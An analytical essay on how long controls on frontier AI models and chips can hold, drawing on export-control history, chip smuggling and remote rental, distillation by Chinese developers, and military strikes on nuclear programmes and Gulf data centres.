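The Commerce Department could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that an answer explaining how to build a cyberweapon might itself be controlled technology. That argument would support filtering such answers better than it would support banning all foreign use. He also notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, because existing law had not traditionally covered it.

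The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. The government soon began to ease its restrictions, first exempting a list of trusted organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees from those on Mythos, according to Tech Policy Press. AP reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) that by 1 July Fable was available to everyone again, but Mythos only to American organisations that the government had approved.

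The State Department could not get the Liberator files back from anyone, but the Commerce Department's June order removed two AI models from worldwide use in an evening, because one company held the weights and ran the servers. Whether the order made anyone safer is less clear. It cut off American customers too for those 18 days, and if Anthropic was right that other models could find the same flaws, it did little to hinder hackers.

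The government has since relied on a nominally voluntary review of new models before release. Center for American Progress calls this de facto licensing. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) points out that the framework is not public, so even which models it covers is uncertain. In August, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar 2026) reported that American open-weight models were exempt. The review therefore omits models that a government could never recall after release, while covering those it could still withdraw.

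Free-speech law may be part of why open weights are hard to regulate. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate them. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech. The reasoning in Bernstein's case supports both sides. The judges protected source code because people write it for other people to read, and nobody can read a trillion weights. But the judges also objected to giving officials unlimited discretion, and that objection fits a private letter that bans a product overnight fairly well.

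### Secrets that lasted

Governments and companies have kept some valuable information secret for years, but others can still discover it independently. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out a practical form of public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ kept his work secret until 1997, but three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology invented the same method in 1977, and PGP later used it.

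Other secrets ended in different ways. IBM discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful code-breaking technique, in 1974 and kept it quiet at the request of the US National Security Agency (NSA). RSA Data Security sold a cipher called RC4, which many exported browsers used, without publishing how it worked. The NSA had a secret attack on Windows called EternalBlue. Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023.

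| Secret | Kept for | How others got it |
|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption | 4 years | Independent invention |
| Differential cryptanalysis | About 16 years | Independent invention |
| RC4 | 7 years | Anonymous post to a mailing list |
| EternalBlue | Reportedly over 5 years | Theft, then publication |
| LLaMA weights | About a week | Leak to a public forum |

These examples probably make secrecy look less effective than it is, because the table omits secrets that nobody has leaked or rediscovered. OpenAI released GPT-4 as a service in March 2023, and no leak of its weights is publicly known. OpenAI let customers use the model without sending them the weights, whereas Meta sent copies of its own model to many people it could not supervise.

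Some technologies are harder to steal because the documents alone are not enough to reproduce them. The US government stopped making Fogbank, a classified warhead material, around 1989. When it needed more about a decade later, its engineers struggled for years to reproduce it, partly because it depended on an impurity that nobody had recorded. Training a frontier model may also depend partly on unrecorded know-how, but the finished weights are more like the exploit EternalBlue, which worked for anyone who had the file. EternalBlue was published in April 2017, and within a month attackers whom the United States later linked to North Korea had used it to spread the WannaCry malware to more than 200,000 computers.

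These cases suggest that governments can control information more effectively while a few organisations hold it than after it is published. Once PGP and the Liberator files were public, controls could still affect what companies sold and what law-abiding people posted, but they could not keep the files from anyone determined to have them. When a few organisations hold the only copies, a government can give them orders, as it did with Anthropic, and good security can keep the file from everyone else. These measures don't stop others from producing an equivalent, and how soon that happens depends largely on how many capable people are working on the same problem. GCHQ had a four-year lead in a field with few academic researchers, whereas several AI companies now train comparable models within months of one another.

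## How long controls on chips and models can hold

Controls on AI can delay a country or group in building a frontier model, matching last year's frontier model, or running a copied model on a large scale, and these delays can differ greatly in length. A country short of chips may be unable to train the best model in the world but able to download one nearly as good a few months later. It may then have too few chips to run the model for everyone who wants to use it.

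### RAND's model of falling costs

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models what happens after a leading developer demonstrates a dangerous capability. In the model, each actor who might want the capability weighs its value against the cost of acquiring it. That cost falls as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads, so the capability becomes worth buying or building for more and more actors. The authorities are willing to let some of them have it but must stop the rest. The number they must stop keeps growing even if the policy never changes, and stopping them all may eventually take more effort than the authorities can sustain.

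The regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, and policy can influence two of them. Governments can do little to stop hardware and algorithms from improving, but Sytsma recommends two ways to gain time. Export controls and rules on cloud access raise the cost of acquiring the capability, which deters actors who thought it barely worth the price, though a great power that badly wants it will pay more. Governments can also invest in enforcement methods whose cost grows slowly as the number of actors to monitor rises.

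Suppose, as an invented example, that each year the price of a capability falls to a third and the number of unauthorised actors who want it triples as a result. A government that starts with ten to watch and can watch at most 100 reaches its limit after 2.1 years, because 3^2.1 is about 10. An export control that doubles the price delays this by only seven or eight months, the time the price takes to halve.

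If the government adopts automatic location checks on chips, and its costs rise only with the square root of the number of actors, the same budget covers 1,000 actors and lasts 4.2 years. To gain as much time through price alone, the export control would have to make the capability ten times as expensive.

### Fewer chips for the same result

As training methods become more efficient, developers need fewer chips to reach the same result. For example, the earlier training run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 29,000 chips if it lasts 100 days. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, the same result needs about 9,600 chips after one year and 3,200 after two. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, the power demand drops from 38 megawatts to about 4 over those two years, which also makes the site much harder to find.

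The threefold rate is an assumption, but it is close to a widely cited estimate. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months across models from 2012 to 2023. Their margin of error ran from five to 14 months, and the two ends of that range lead to very different compute requirements within two years.

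| Compute needed halves every | Chips at the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 29,000 | 5,500 | 1,000 |
| 8 months | 29,000 | 10,200 | 3,600 |
| 14 months | 29,000 | 16,000 | 8,800 |

These figures assume that the chips stay the same. A chip twice as fast would halve every number in the table. AI systems are also doing a growing share of AI research, which could make efficiency rise faster than it did up to 2023. But Scher cites work by Gundlach and colleagues showing that the benefit of several of the most important improvements depends on the scale of the training run, so a group with a small cluster may gain less than the average.

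### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but the chips have kept arriving. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report from the investigative non-profit C4ADS, uses Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace how they probably get there. Universities acquire some, and others pass through Southeast Asia, much as weapons reach an embargoed state through its neighbours.

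China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Smuggling would produce this gap, because American rules give shippers more reason to hide servers when they leave Malaysia than when they reach China. But two countries often record the same trade differently for innocent reasons, such as a stop in a third port. If the whole $3.2 billion difference was smuggled, and servers cost about $35,000 per chip, then about 90,000 chips were smuggled, enough for three of the 29,000-chip training runs at once.

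The highest estimates are far larger. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* reports analysts' claims that banned chips that together draw more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, that is about 13 times the Malaysian estimate, which covers only one route over two years. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Finding banned chips at a state-owned company makes it hard to believe that smuggling is confined to small traders, but the total can't be estimated from one network.

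*Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (Outlook India, 2026) reports that researchers found traces of these restricted chips in the models. Such traces can show which chips a developer used, but the developer might have rented them abroad.

In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. People involved had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fictitious company. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with diverting servers to China, and alleged that the group had used dummy servers to deceive inspectors. If the allegation is true, counting boxes is not a reliable way to verify chip inventories. Inspectors could detect dummies by requiring every chip to answer the cryptographic challenge used in location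 checks, which a dummy could not do.

The largest known case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company. According to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), it bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, and is also suspected of smuggling chips into China. On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist, which bars it from buying American chips (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). The department also listed six affiliates (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*).

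The blacklisting came late. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* recounts reports that the department had paused its investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted officials, and that the listing then stalled for months. It went ahead after a public scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a Megaspeed executive. Supporters of chip controls count on having few suppliers to supervise, but a dominant supplier can have a great deal of influence over the officials who supervise it. A blacklisting also stops only future purchases and doesn't recover any servers already in China.

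### Rented chips

A Chinese developer can also train a model on chips that never enter China, for instance by renting a cluster in Malaysia, uploading its code and data, and downloading the finished weights. The chips stay where the exporter said they would be, so customs officers have nothing to seize and a location check would find nothing wrong.

Bresnick (2026) reports in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that ByteDance and Alibaba both train models this way. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. If that is right, four years of controls left much of the supply open, and closing both routes could nearly halve the compute available to Chinese developers, at least until they found replacements.

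The United States finally restricted remote use of chips in November 2026. Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, which many developers used in 2023 and 2024, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

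That threshold is low enough to cover a large training run. The rule adds up the compute of linked data centres that work as a unit, which makes it harder to avoid by dividing the 29,000-chip run among 39 sites with fewer than 760 chips each. Existing providers above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to obtain licences. The rule depends heavily on what exporters and data centres know about their customers, so a shell company with a hidden Chinese owner may still evade it.

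The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American-owned buyers. CoCom's controls on exports to the Soviet bloc expanded in a similar way. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, find that this growth weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect, and that the Soviet Union obtained key technologies anyway. The comparison somewhat understates the prospects for chip controls, since CoCom had to restrain many more suppliers. But Washington now needs help from Southeast Asian governments that profit from the data centres, and adding a country to the rule gives its government a reason to resent the controls.

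### Chinese chips and the compute gap

If smuggling and renting both stopped, China would have to rely on its own chips, and it does not make nearly enough. Huawei, its leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia, because its chips are slower and it makes fewer of them, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). Bresnick gives a lower estimate, in which Huawei makes 750,000 of its newest chips this year and produces less than 1% as much computing capacity as its American competitors. Bresnick's estimate is lower partly because it counts other American designers besides Nvidia, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

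In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, so the main constraint is the lack of chips.

Somala and Bye expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but not to catch up, because export controls restrict what it most needs to expand. Chinese factories still lack the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and Bresnick describes the older methods they use instead as highly inefficient. Controls on chip-making equipment may last longer than controls on chips, because lithography machines are enormous and need continual service from their maker, while a smuggler can hide a few servers in a container.

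Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that tighter controls only speed up China's drive for self-reliance. Bresnick replies that China would pursue self-reliance anyway, because it knows that Washington could cut off supplies at any time. Beijing has already told data centres to buy more than half their chips from Chinese producers. Bresnick's reply is good on what China wants but weaker on how fast China can become self-reliant, because a Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, and those sales help to pay for Huawei's next chip.

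Rhodium Group estimates how much enforcement matters by comparing the computing capacity installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. In the looser scenario, the US government lets Chinese firms rent chips through large American cloud companies. In the stricter scenario, the government stops smuggling and unlicensed remote use and withdraws permission to sell China the H200, an older Nvidia chip. The table shows how many times larger American compute would be in 2030 under each scenario.

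| US policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement multiplies the compute gap by about 3.4 if Chinese chip production grows slowly, but by only about 1.7 if it grows quickly. If training efficiency triples each year, those factors are worth about 13 months and six months. This conversion is rough because it assumes that compute and training methods alone determine how good a model is. But it suggests that even successful enforcement would add something like half a year to a year to China's delay in building a frontier model, depending on how quickly Chinese chip production grows.

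Rhodium Group thinks a muddled outcome between the two scenarios is more likely than either. Others who favour controls also expect only limited results from them. Bresnick calls them "a delaying tactic", and Wessner (2026) argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that they cannot secure lasting American leadership without sustained investment in innovation.

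### Matching last year's model

Chinese models are much closer to American ones in performance than the shortage of chips would suggest. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, compared test scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). The best model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American model with downloadable weights, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind them.

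Rhodium Group projects that without tighter enforcement, the US will have about six times as much compute as China in 2027. If efficiency triples each year, a developer with a sixth of the leader's compute would need about 20 months to repeat the leader's result, which is much longer than the actual lag.

There are several possible reasons Chinese models appear to be only three months behind. American companies use much of their compute to serve customers and divide the rest among competing projects, so the gap between the largest single training runs may be narrower than the gap in total compute. Chinese developers can learn which ideas are worth trying from published research and successful products. Public tests may also overstate their models' abilities, because a developer can prepare for a familiar test. The comparison leaves out the stronger models that leading laboratories have not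 released, so the true distance to the frontier is longer than three months.

The disputed explanation is distillation, in which a developer opens many accounts with an AI company, sends its model millions of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

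Training on that much material takes very little compute. Suppose each exchange contains 2,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), for a total of 32 billion tokens. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so a model that uses 50 billion weights at a time needs around 10²² operations. That is a ten-thousandth of the 10²⁶-operation run, and 29 chips could do it in ten days. No realistic chip control could prevent training on this scale, but the developer must already have a capable model, and building one still takes a large cluster.

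The Next Web reported that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation. The practice is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026), an unnamed US official said the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials had reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique.

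Both sides have an interest in their answer. If distillation is the main reason for the narrow gap, the US government can blame cheating rather than weak controls, while Chinese developers would like credit for their own work. Better evidence would come from tracking the gap after American companies blocked the accounts, but nobody has published a clean test of this kind. A developer that relied mostly on copied answers should fall further behind than one with good methods of its own.

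Blocking access completely would stop most distillation, but it has serious drawbacks, as the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic showed in June. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. That may be right, but the government lifted the restriction only after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards, so officials may have lifted it because they got what they wanted.

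Most actors can match last year's model without training their own, by waiting for someone else to release one. A group with a few dozen chips can then run a model that was near the frontier some months earlier, and neither the 29,000-chip calculation nor the Chinese compute gap limits such a group. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints, but that developers lose control once they publish the weights. The evidence here favours the sceptics. Controls might delay a public release by making the next Chinese model harder to train, but so far the delay has been months.

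### Running a copied model at scale

Theft could eliminate even those months, though the known cases have been less serious than people fear. In January 2024 an employee of an early customer of Mistral, a French AI company, leaked a version of one of Mistral's models, as the company's chief executive confirmed. The employee already had the file, as did whoever leaked Meta's LLaMA the year before. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The files he stole described Google's AI chips and supercomputing systems and did not include the weights of a leading model.

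No foreign government is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a leading closed model. This is weak evidence that none has, because the owner may not notice a theft, and a government that discovers one may keep quiet. Foreign governments may also not have needed to steal weights, since a rival that can match a model within a few months by other means has less reason to risk stealing it. That would change if one company developed a capability that others could not reproduce.

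Whoever obtains the weights, by theft or by download, can copy them freely but still needs chips to run each copy. If a cluster of 64 chips can serve 500 users at a time, a small group would need only one cluster, which it could rent. A government that wants a million AI agents working at once would need 2,000 clusters, or 128,000 chips, over four times as many as the 29,000-chip training run used. Better software will reduce the number of chips needed per user, as it does for training, but governments and companies may respond by running more agents.

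This shortage seems to affect China. Bresnick cites reports that officials told Chinese AI companies to run models on domestic chips, but considered allowing imports of Nvidia's H200 for advanced research. That is a sensible way to ration a scarce import, but it also suggests that Chinese chips are good enough for much of the work of running models, so the delay in running models may end earlier than the delay in training them.

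Stricter chip controls would also affect the Chinese military unevenly, hindering some projects but not others. Bresnick describes a study of thousands of Chinese military procurement documents that found requests for language models, battlefield data analysis and drone swarms. Running language models and combining data from many sensors require advanced chips, but several uses of computer vision do not.

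Chip controls could therefore limit how many copies of a model a rival state runs long after they stop hindering a small group that needs only one. To guard against such a group, Sytsma recommends using the time gained to govern the other inputs it needs to turn a capability into harm. These inputs vary by type of attack, and they may stay scarce and governable after the models no longer are.

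## Whether attacking a weapons programme stops it

Most of the evidence comes from nuclear programmes, because states have seldom used force just to keep a country from acquiring conventional weapons. The exceptions are mostly attacks on shipments and depots.

### Arms bound for Hezbollah

Israel's campaign in Syria is the longest against a supply of conventional arms. From January 2013, Israeli aircraft attacked convoys, warehouses and airports that Iran was using to supply Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement. Israel's departing air force commander said in 2017 that there had been nearly 100 attacks in five years, and a year later an Israeli minister said there had been more than 200 in two years.

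Israel's attacks did not stop Hezbollah from arming. By common estimates, the group had about 15,000 rockets and missiles in 2006 and between 120,000 and 200,000 in 2023, though part of that growth came before 2013. Israel's narrower aim was to keep the most dangerous weapons, such as guided missiles and modern air defences, from reaching the group. It probably had some success, since most analysts thought only a small part of the arsenal was guided.

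But Iran adapted by sending parts, as it did in Yemen. A guidance kit turns an ordinary rocket into an accurate one and is much easier to hide than a missile. In 2022 Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, said the group was converting rockets inside Lebanon.

Nobody outside Iran and Hezbollah knows how many shipments got through. The biggest blow to the route came in December 2024, when rebels overthrew Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad. Within a week, Hezbollah's new leader admitted that the group had lost its supply line through Syria.

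### Osirak

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, in under two minutes. In 1979 Israeli agents had damaged the reactor's cores with explosives while the cores were still in France, but the project went ahead.

Supporters of the Osiraq raid say that without it Iraq would have had a nuclear weapon by the Gulf War of 1991. Reiter disagrees in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (2005). A bomb needs at least 5 kilograms of plutonium. Estimates of how much the reactor could make in a year were 1 kilogram (the CIA), 2 (the Iraqis), 4 (the French) and 8 (the Israelis). At those rates, making enough for one bomb would have taken between eight months and five years. The US Congressional Research Service thought 10 to 30 years more likely.

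All these estimates assumed that nobody would notice what Iraq was doing. Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times, while French technicians worked at the site and reported daily. It would also have used up fuel faster than research required, and France could have stopped supplying more.

After the raid on Osirak, Saddam Hussein brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist he had imprisoned, and told him to build a bomb in secret. Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the reactor was in ruins while work on the bomb continued elsewhere.

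Jeremy Tamsett offers the best defence of the raid. He argues that it forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which proved too difficult to finish by 1991. Reiter replies that Iraq was making progress with enrichment. By August 1990 it had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000, and Jafar expected enough uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994. Iraq also had several unsolved problems with bomb design, which would have delayed a plutonium weapon just as much.

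Reiter's figures show that the programme grew after the raid, but not that the raid caused the growth. Iraq was at war with Iran until 1988 and had other reasons to want a bomb. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) draws on newer Iraqi sources and finds that the attack set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also pushed it onto a slower and harder technical route. Even so, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear capability a decade later.

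The two scholars differ on what Israel interrupted. Reiter writes that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon, which would mean the raid redirected an existing effort. His source is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist, and Reiter notes that several people accuse Hamza of exaggeration. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, the raid helped create the danger it was meant to remove. The official American inquiry of 2004, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005), also links the loss of the reactor to Iraq's turn towards secret enrichment.

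Bombing in the 1991 war did not end Iraq's nuclear programme either. Fuhrmann reports in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that many American bombs missed the nuclear sites, and that some sites escaped because the United States did not know about them. After the war, UN inspectors found and dismantled much of what remained, using powers that Iraq accepted only because it had lost.

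### Syria in 2007

The strike that looks most like a success came in September 2007, when Israel destroyed a reactor at al-Kibar in eastern Syria. North Korea had helped build the reactor, which was not yet running. Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more, and is not known to have tried to replace the reactor.

Syria had one important site and depended on a foreign supplier, so Israel's raid left it little to rebuild from. Israel also kept quiet about the raid for more than ten years, which allowed Assad to ignore it instead of retaliating. A government that followed the advice to announce its red lines on AI would give up that advantage. Civil war then broke out in Syria in 2011 and Assad lost control of the area for several years, so nobody can say how long the raid alone would have kept Syria from trying again.

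Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, suggests why attacks on Syria and Iraq had different results from those one would expect in Iran. After an attack, a state at an early stage may find it too expensive to start again, and its suppliers may back out. A state that can already make its own nuclear fuel can rebuild faster, has more officials and scientists with a stake in rebuilding, and has a new reason to want a deterrent. The brief calls this a plausible hypothesis. It finds arguably only three cases of limited attacks on nuclear facilities (occupied Norway in 1942–43, Osirak and al-Kibar), and Iraq does not fit the hypothesis neatly, because its programme was small when it was attacked in 1981 and it later built a larger one.

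### What happens across many cases

Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, two American political scientists, collected every case they could find in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), they used the cases from 1941 to 2000 to study when this happens. They found it more likely when the two states had a history of violent conflict, when their foreign policy interests diverged, and when the target was highly autocratic.

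The coefficient for violent conflict is 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.9 to 4.8. The effect's direction is therefore fairly certain, but the estimate of its size is imprecise. Another team re-ran the original data and code in 2020 and got the same figure. This confirms the calculation but not the choice of cases, since evidence that a government "seriously considered" an attack often depends on which archives it has opened.

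In the 2009 version of their paper, Fuhrmann and Kreps say their results challenge the idea that fear of retaliation or condemnation deters attackers. Some cases in Fuhrmann's later chapter don't fit this well. India planned to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s but held back, partly because it expected international condemnation. The United States left Chinese and North Korean facilities alone partly because of the military consequences it expected. Perhaps such fears matter less when the attacker feels threatened enough, which is how Fuhrmann and Kreps interpret their results.

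A study of 16 attacks on nuclear programmes between 1942 and 2007 found that peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime attacks did worse, because bombs missed or the attacker did not know where the important sites were. The attacks that caused real delay came well before the target was close to a bomb, when attacks are hardest to justify in law.

The finding about peacetime strikes rests on only two cases, Osirak and al-Kibar (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2012, *Military Strikes against Iran’s Nuclear Facilities*), and Reiter disputes the effect of the Osirak strike.

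In that article they also predicted that an attack on Iran would probably not work, because Iran had spread its facilities out, might have secret ones, and had the scientists to rebuild without foreign help. They thought an attack was less likely than the news suggested, and pointed out that Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. The two countries exchanged missile and air attacks in 2024, so the strikes of June 2025 are consistent with the theory, even though their forecast about the likelihood of an attack has held up poorly.

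### Iran since June 2025

Iran's nuclear programme had already faced years of covert attacks. The Stuxnet worm broke about 1,000 centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant in 2009 and 2010, and Iran replaced them within months.

On 13 June 2025 Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign against Iran, and the United States joined towards the end. American aircraft dropped their largest conventional bombs on Fordow, an enrichment plant deep under a mountain, and cruise missiles hit Natanz and Isfahan, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*. All three sites had been under IAEA safeguards.

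Estimates of how long the strikes delayed Iran's nuclear programme differed from the start. A leaked early assessment by US military intelligence estimated a few months. In July 2025 the Pentagon said one to two years, and Israel's atomic energy commission said many years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could have some centrifuges enriching uranium again within months. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* describes the same split between those who think the strikes set Iran back by months and those who think they dismantled the programme for years.

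Some of this disagreement comes from people answering different questions. Running a few centrifuges again is much quicker than rebuilding Natanz, and neither is the same as making a bomb. A country that already has highly enriched uranium may need only a small plant to enrich it the rest of the way for a bomb.

Iran has, or had, a stockpile of highly enriched uranium. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026) gives the IAEA's figure of 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it to the 90% normally used in weapons. Most of the enrichment work is already done at 60%. About 1,400 kilograms of natural uranium contain 10 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs. At 60% enrichment, about 17 kilograms of uranium contain the same amount, and at 90%, about 11 kilograms do.

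The IAEA's guidelines call for inspectors to check such material every month. By November 2026, they had not verified it for 17 months. Iran had not let them into any of the bombed sites, and the only facility they had inspected was the power station at Bushehr, which runs on Russian fuel.

The IAEA also still does not know exactly where Iran's new enrichment plant at Isfahan is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran told the agency about the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Diplomats believe it is in tunnels under the Isfahan complex. Grossi said in March 2026 that the same tunnels held a significant share of the most highly enriched uranium, according to i24NEWS's *IAEA raises alarm over lack of access to Iran’s Isfahan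 enrichment plant* (2026). The 2025 strikes hit the tunnel entrances. Iran says the plant itself was attacked, but nobody outside Iran has been able to check.

The strikes did great damage. Reuters describes Iran's other enrichment plants as destroyed or badly damaged. BESA Center's *Israel's Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran* (2025), a favourable Israeli account, credits Israel with incapacitating all three countries' programmes. That claim is easy to defend for Syria, but for Iran it concerns things that inspectors cannot see.

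A second and larger war began on 28 February 2026. American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and hit command centres, air defences, missile sites and nuclear facilities. In May the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, judged that the attacks had badly set back weaponisation, the work of turning enriched uranium into a usable bomb. *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) summarises the institute's reasons, which include the deaths of key personnel and the loss of critical facilities.

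Killing specialists may delay a programme longer than destroying buildings does, because experience takes years to replace. But weaponisation needs only small workshops, and Arms Control Association's *Iran’s Nuclear Program After the Strikes* warns that it would be harder to detect and disrupt than enrichment. The paper also notes that American intelligence still judged in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon. If that judgement was right, any delay was to a bomb project that Iran might have decided to start, so it can't be measured as time added to an existing one.

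The Council on Foreign Relations' *Better Than Nothing Deals* concludes that even a full-scale air war cannot destroy a nuclear programme the size of Iran's without ground troops. In June 2026 a negotiated return of inspectors looked possible. Pandey (2026), in *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*, reported that IAEA chief Grossi expected access under an interim deal between the United States and Iran. By November Iran was refusing to discuss monitoring, and the American president was threatening more attacks. The United States has offered up to $20 million for information on the programme, which suggests gaps in its own knowledge.

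Whether Iran now wants a bomb more than before is just as uncertain. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's political, religious leaders shift positions to support nuclear weapons* describes growing support for a bomb among leaders who used to endorse Khamenei's religious ruling against it. On 13 November 2026, Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* reported a debate in parliament on leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Such talk is also a way to bargain. Michael Eisenstadt of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, whose analysis Iran International reported, thinks the 2025 strikes could strengthen those who want a bomb. They could also make Iran keep its options open without building one, because it has learned how exposed it is to spies and aircraft.

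*What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) finds that being close to a bomb did not protect Iran, and that from 2023 to 2025 Iran's security fell as its nuclear capability rose. An Iranian official could take that as a reason to give up the programme or to build a bomb.

### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

No state is known to have attacked a data centre to stop an AI project. The closest precedent came on 1 March 2026, the day after the second war began, when Iranian drones damaged three Amazon sites. Two sites in the United Arab Emirates were hit directly, and a nearby strike damaged the third, in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage and power failures, and in places the water used to fight fires ruined more equipment.

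Amazon divides its computing in the Emirates among three groups of data centres, kept apart so that a fire or flood in one leaves the others working. Customers' systems can usually survive the loss of one group. The drones disabled much of two groups, so storage and computing services failed, affecting banks and a ride-hailing company, among others. Both groups were still badly impaired days later, and Amazon warned that recovery would take a long time because the damage was physical.

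Amazon advised customers to move their work to its data centres in other parts of the world. Companies with recent copies of their data abroad could do this fairly quickly, since a banking app needs only ordinary servers. It was much harder for companies that had kept everything in the Gulf, perhaps because local law required it.

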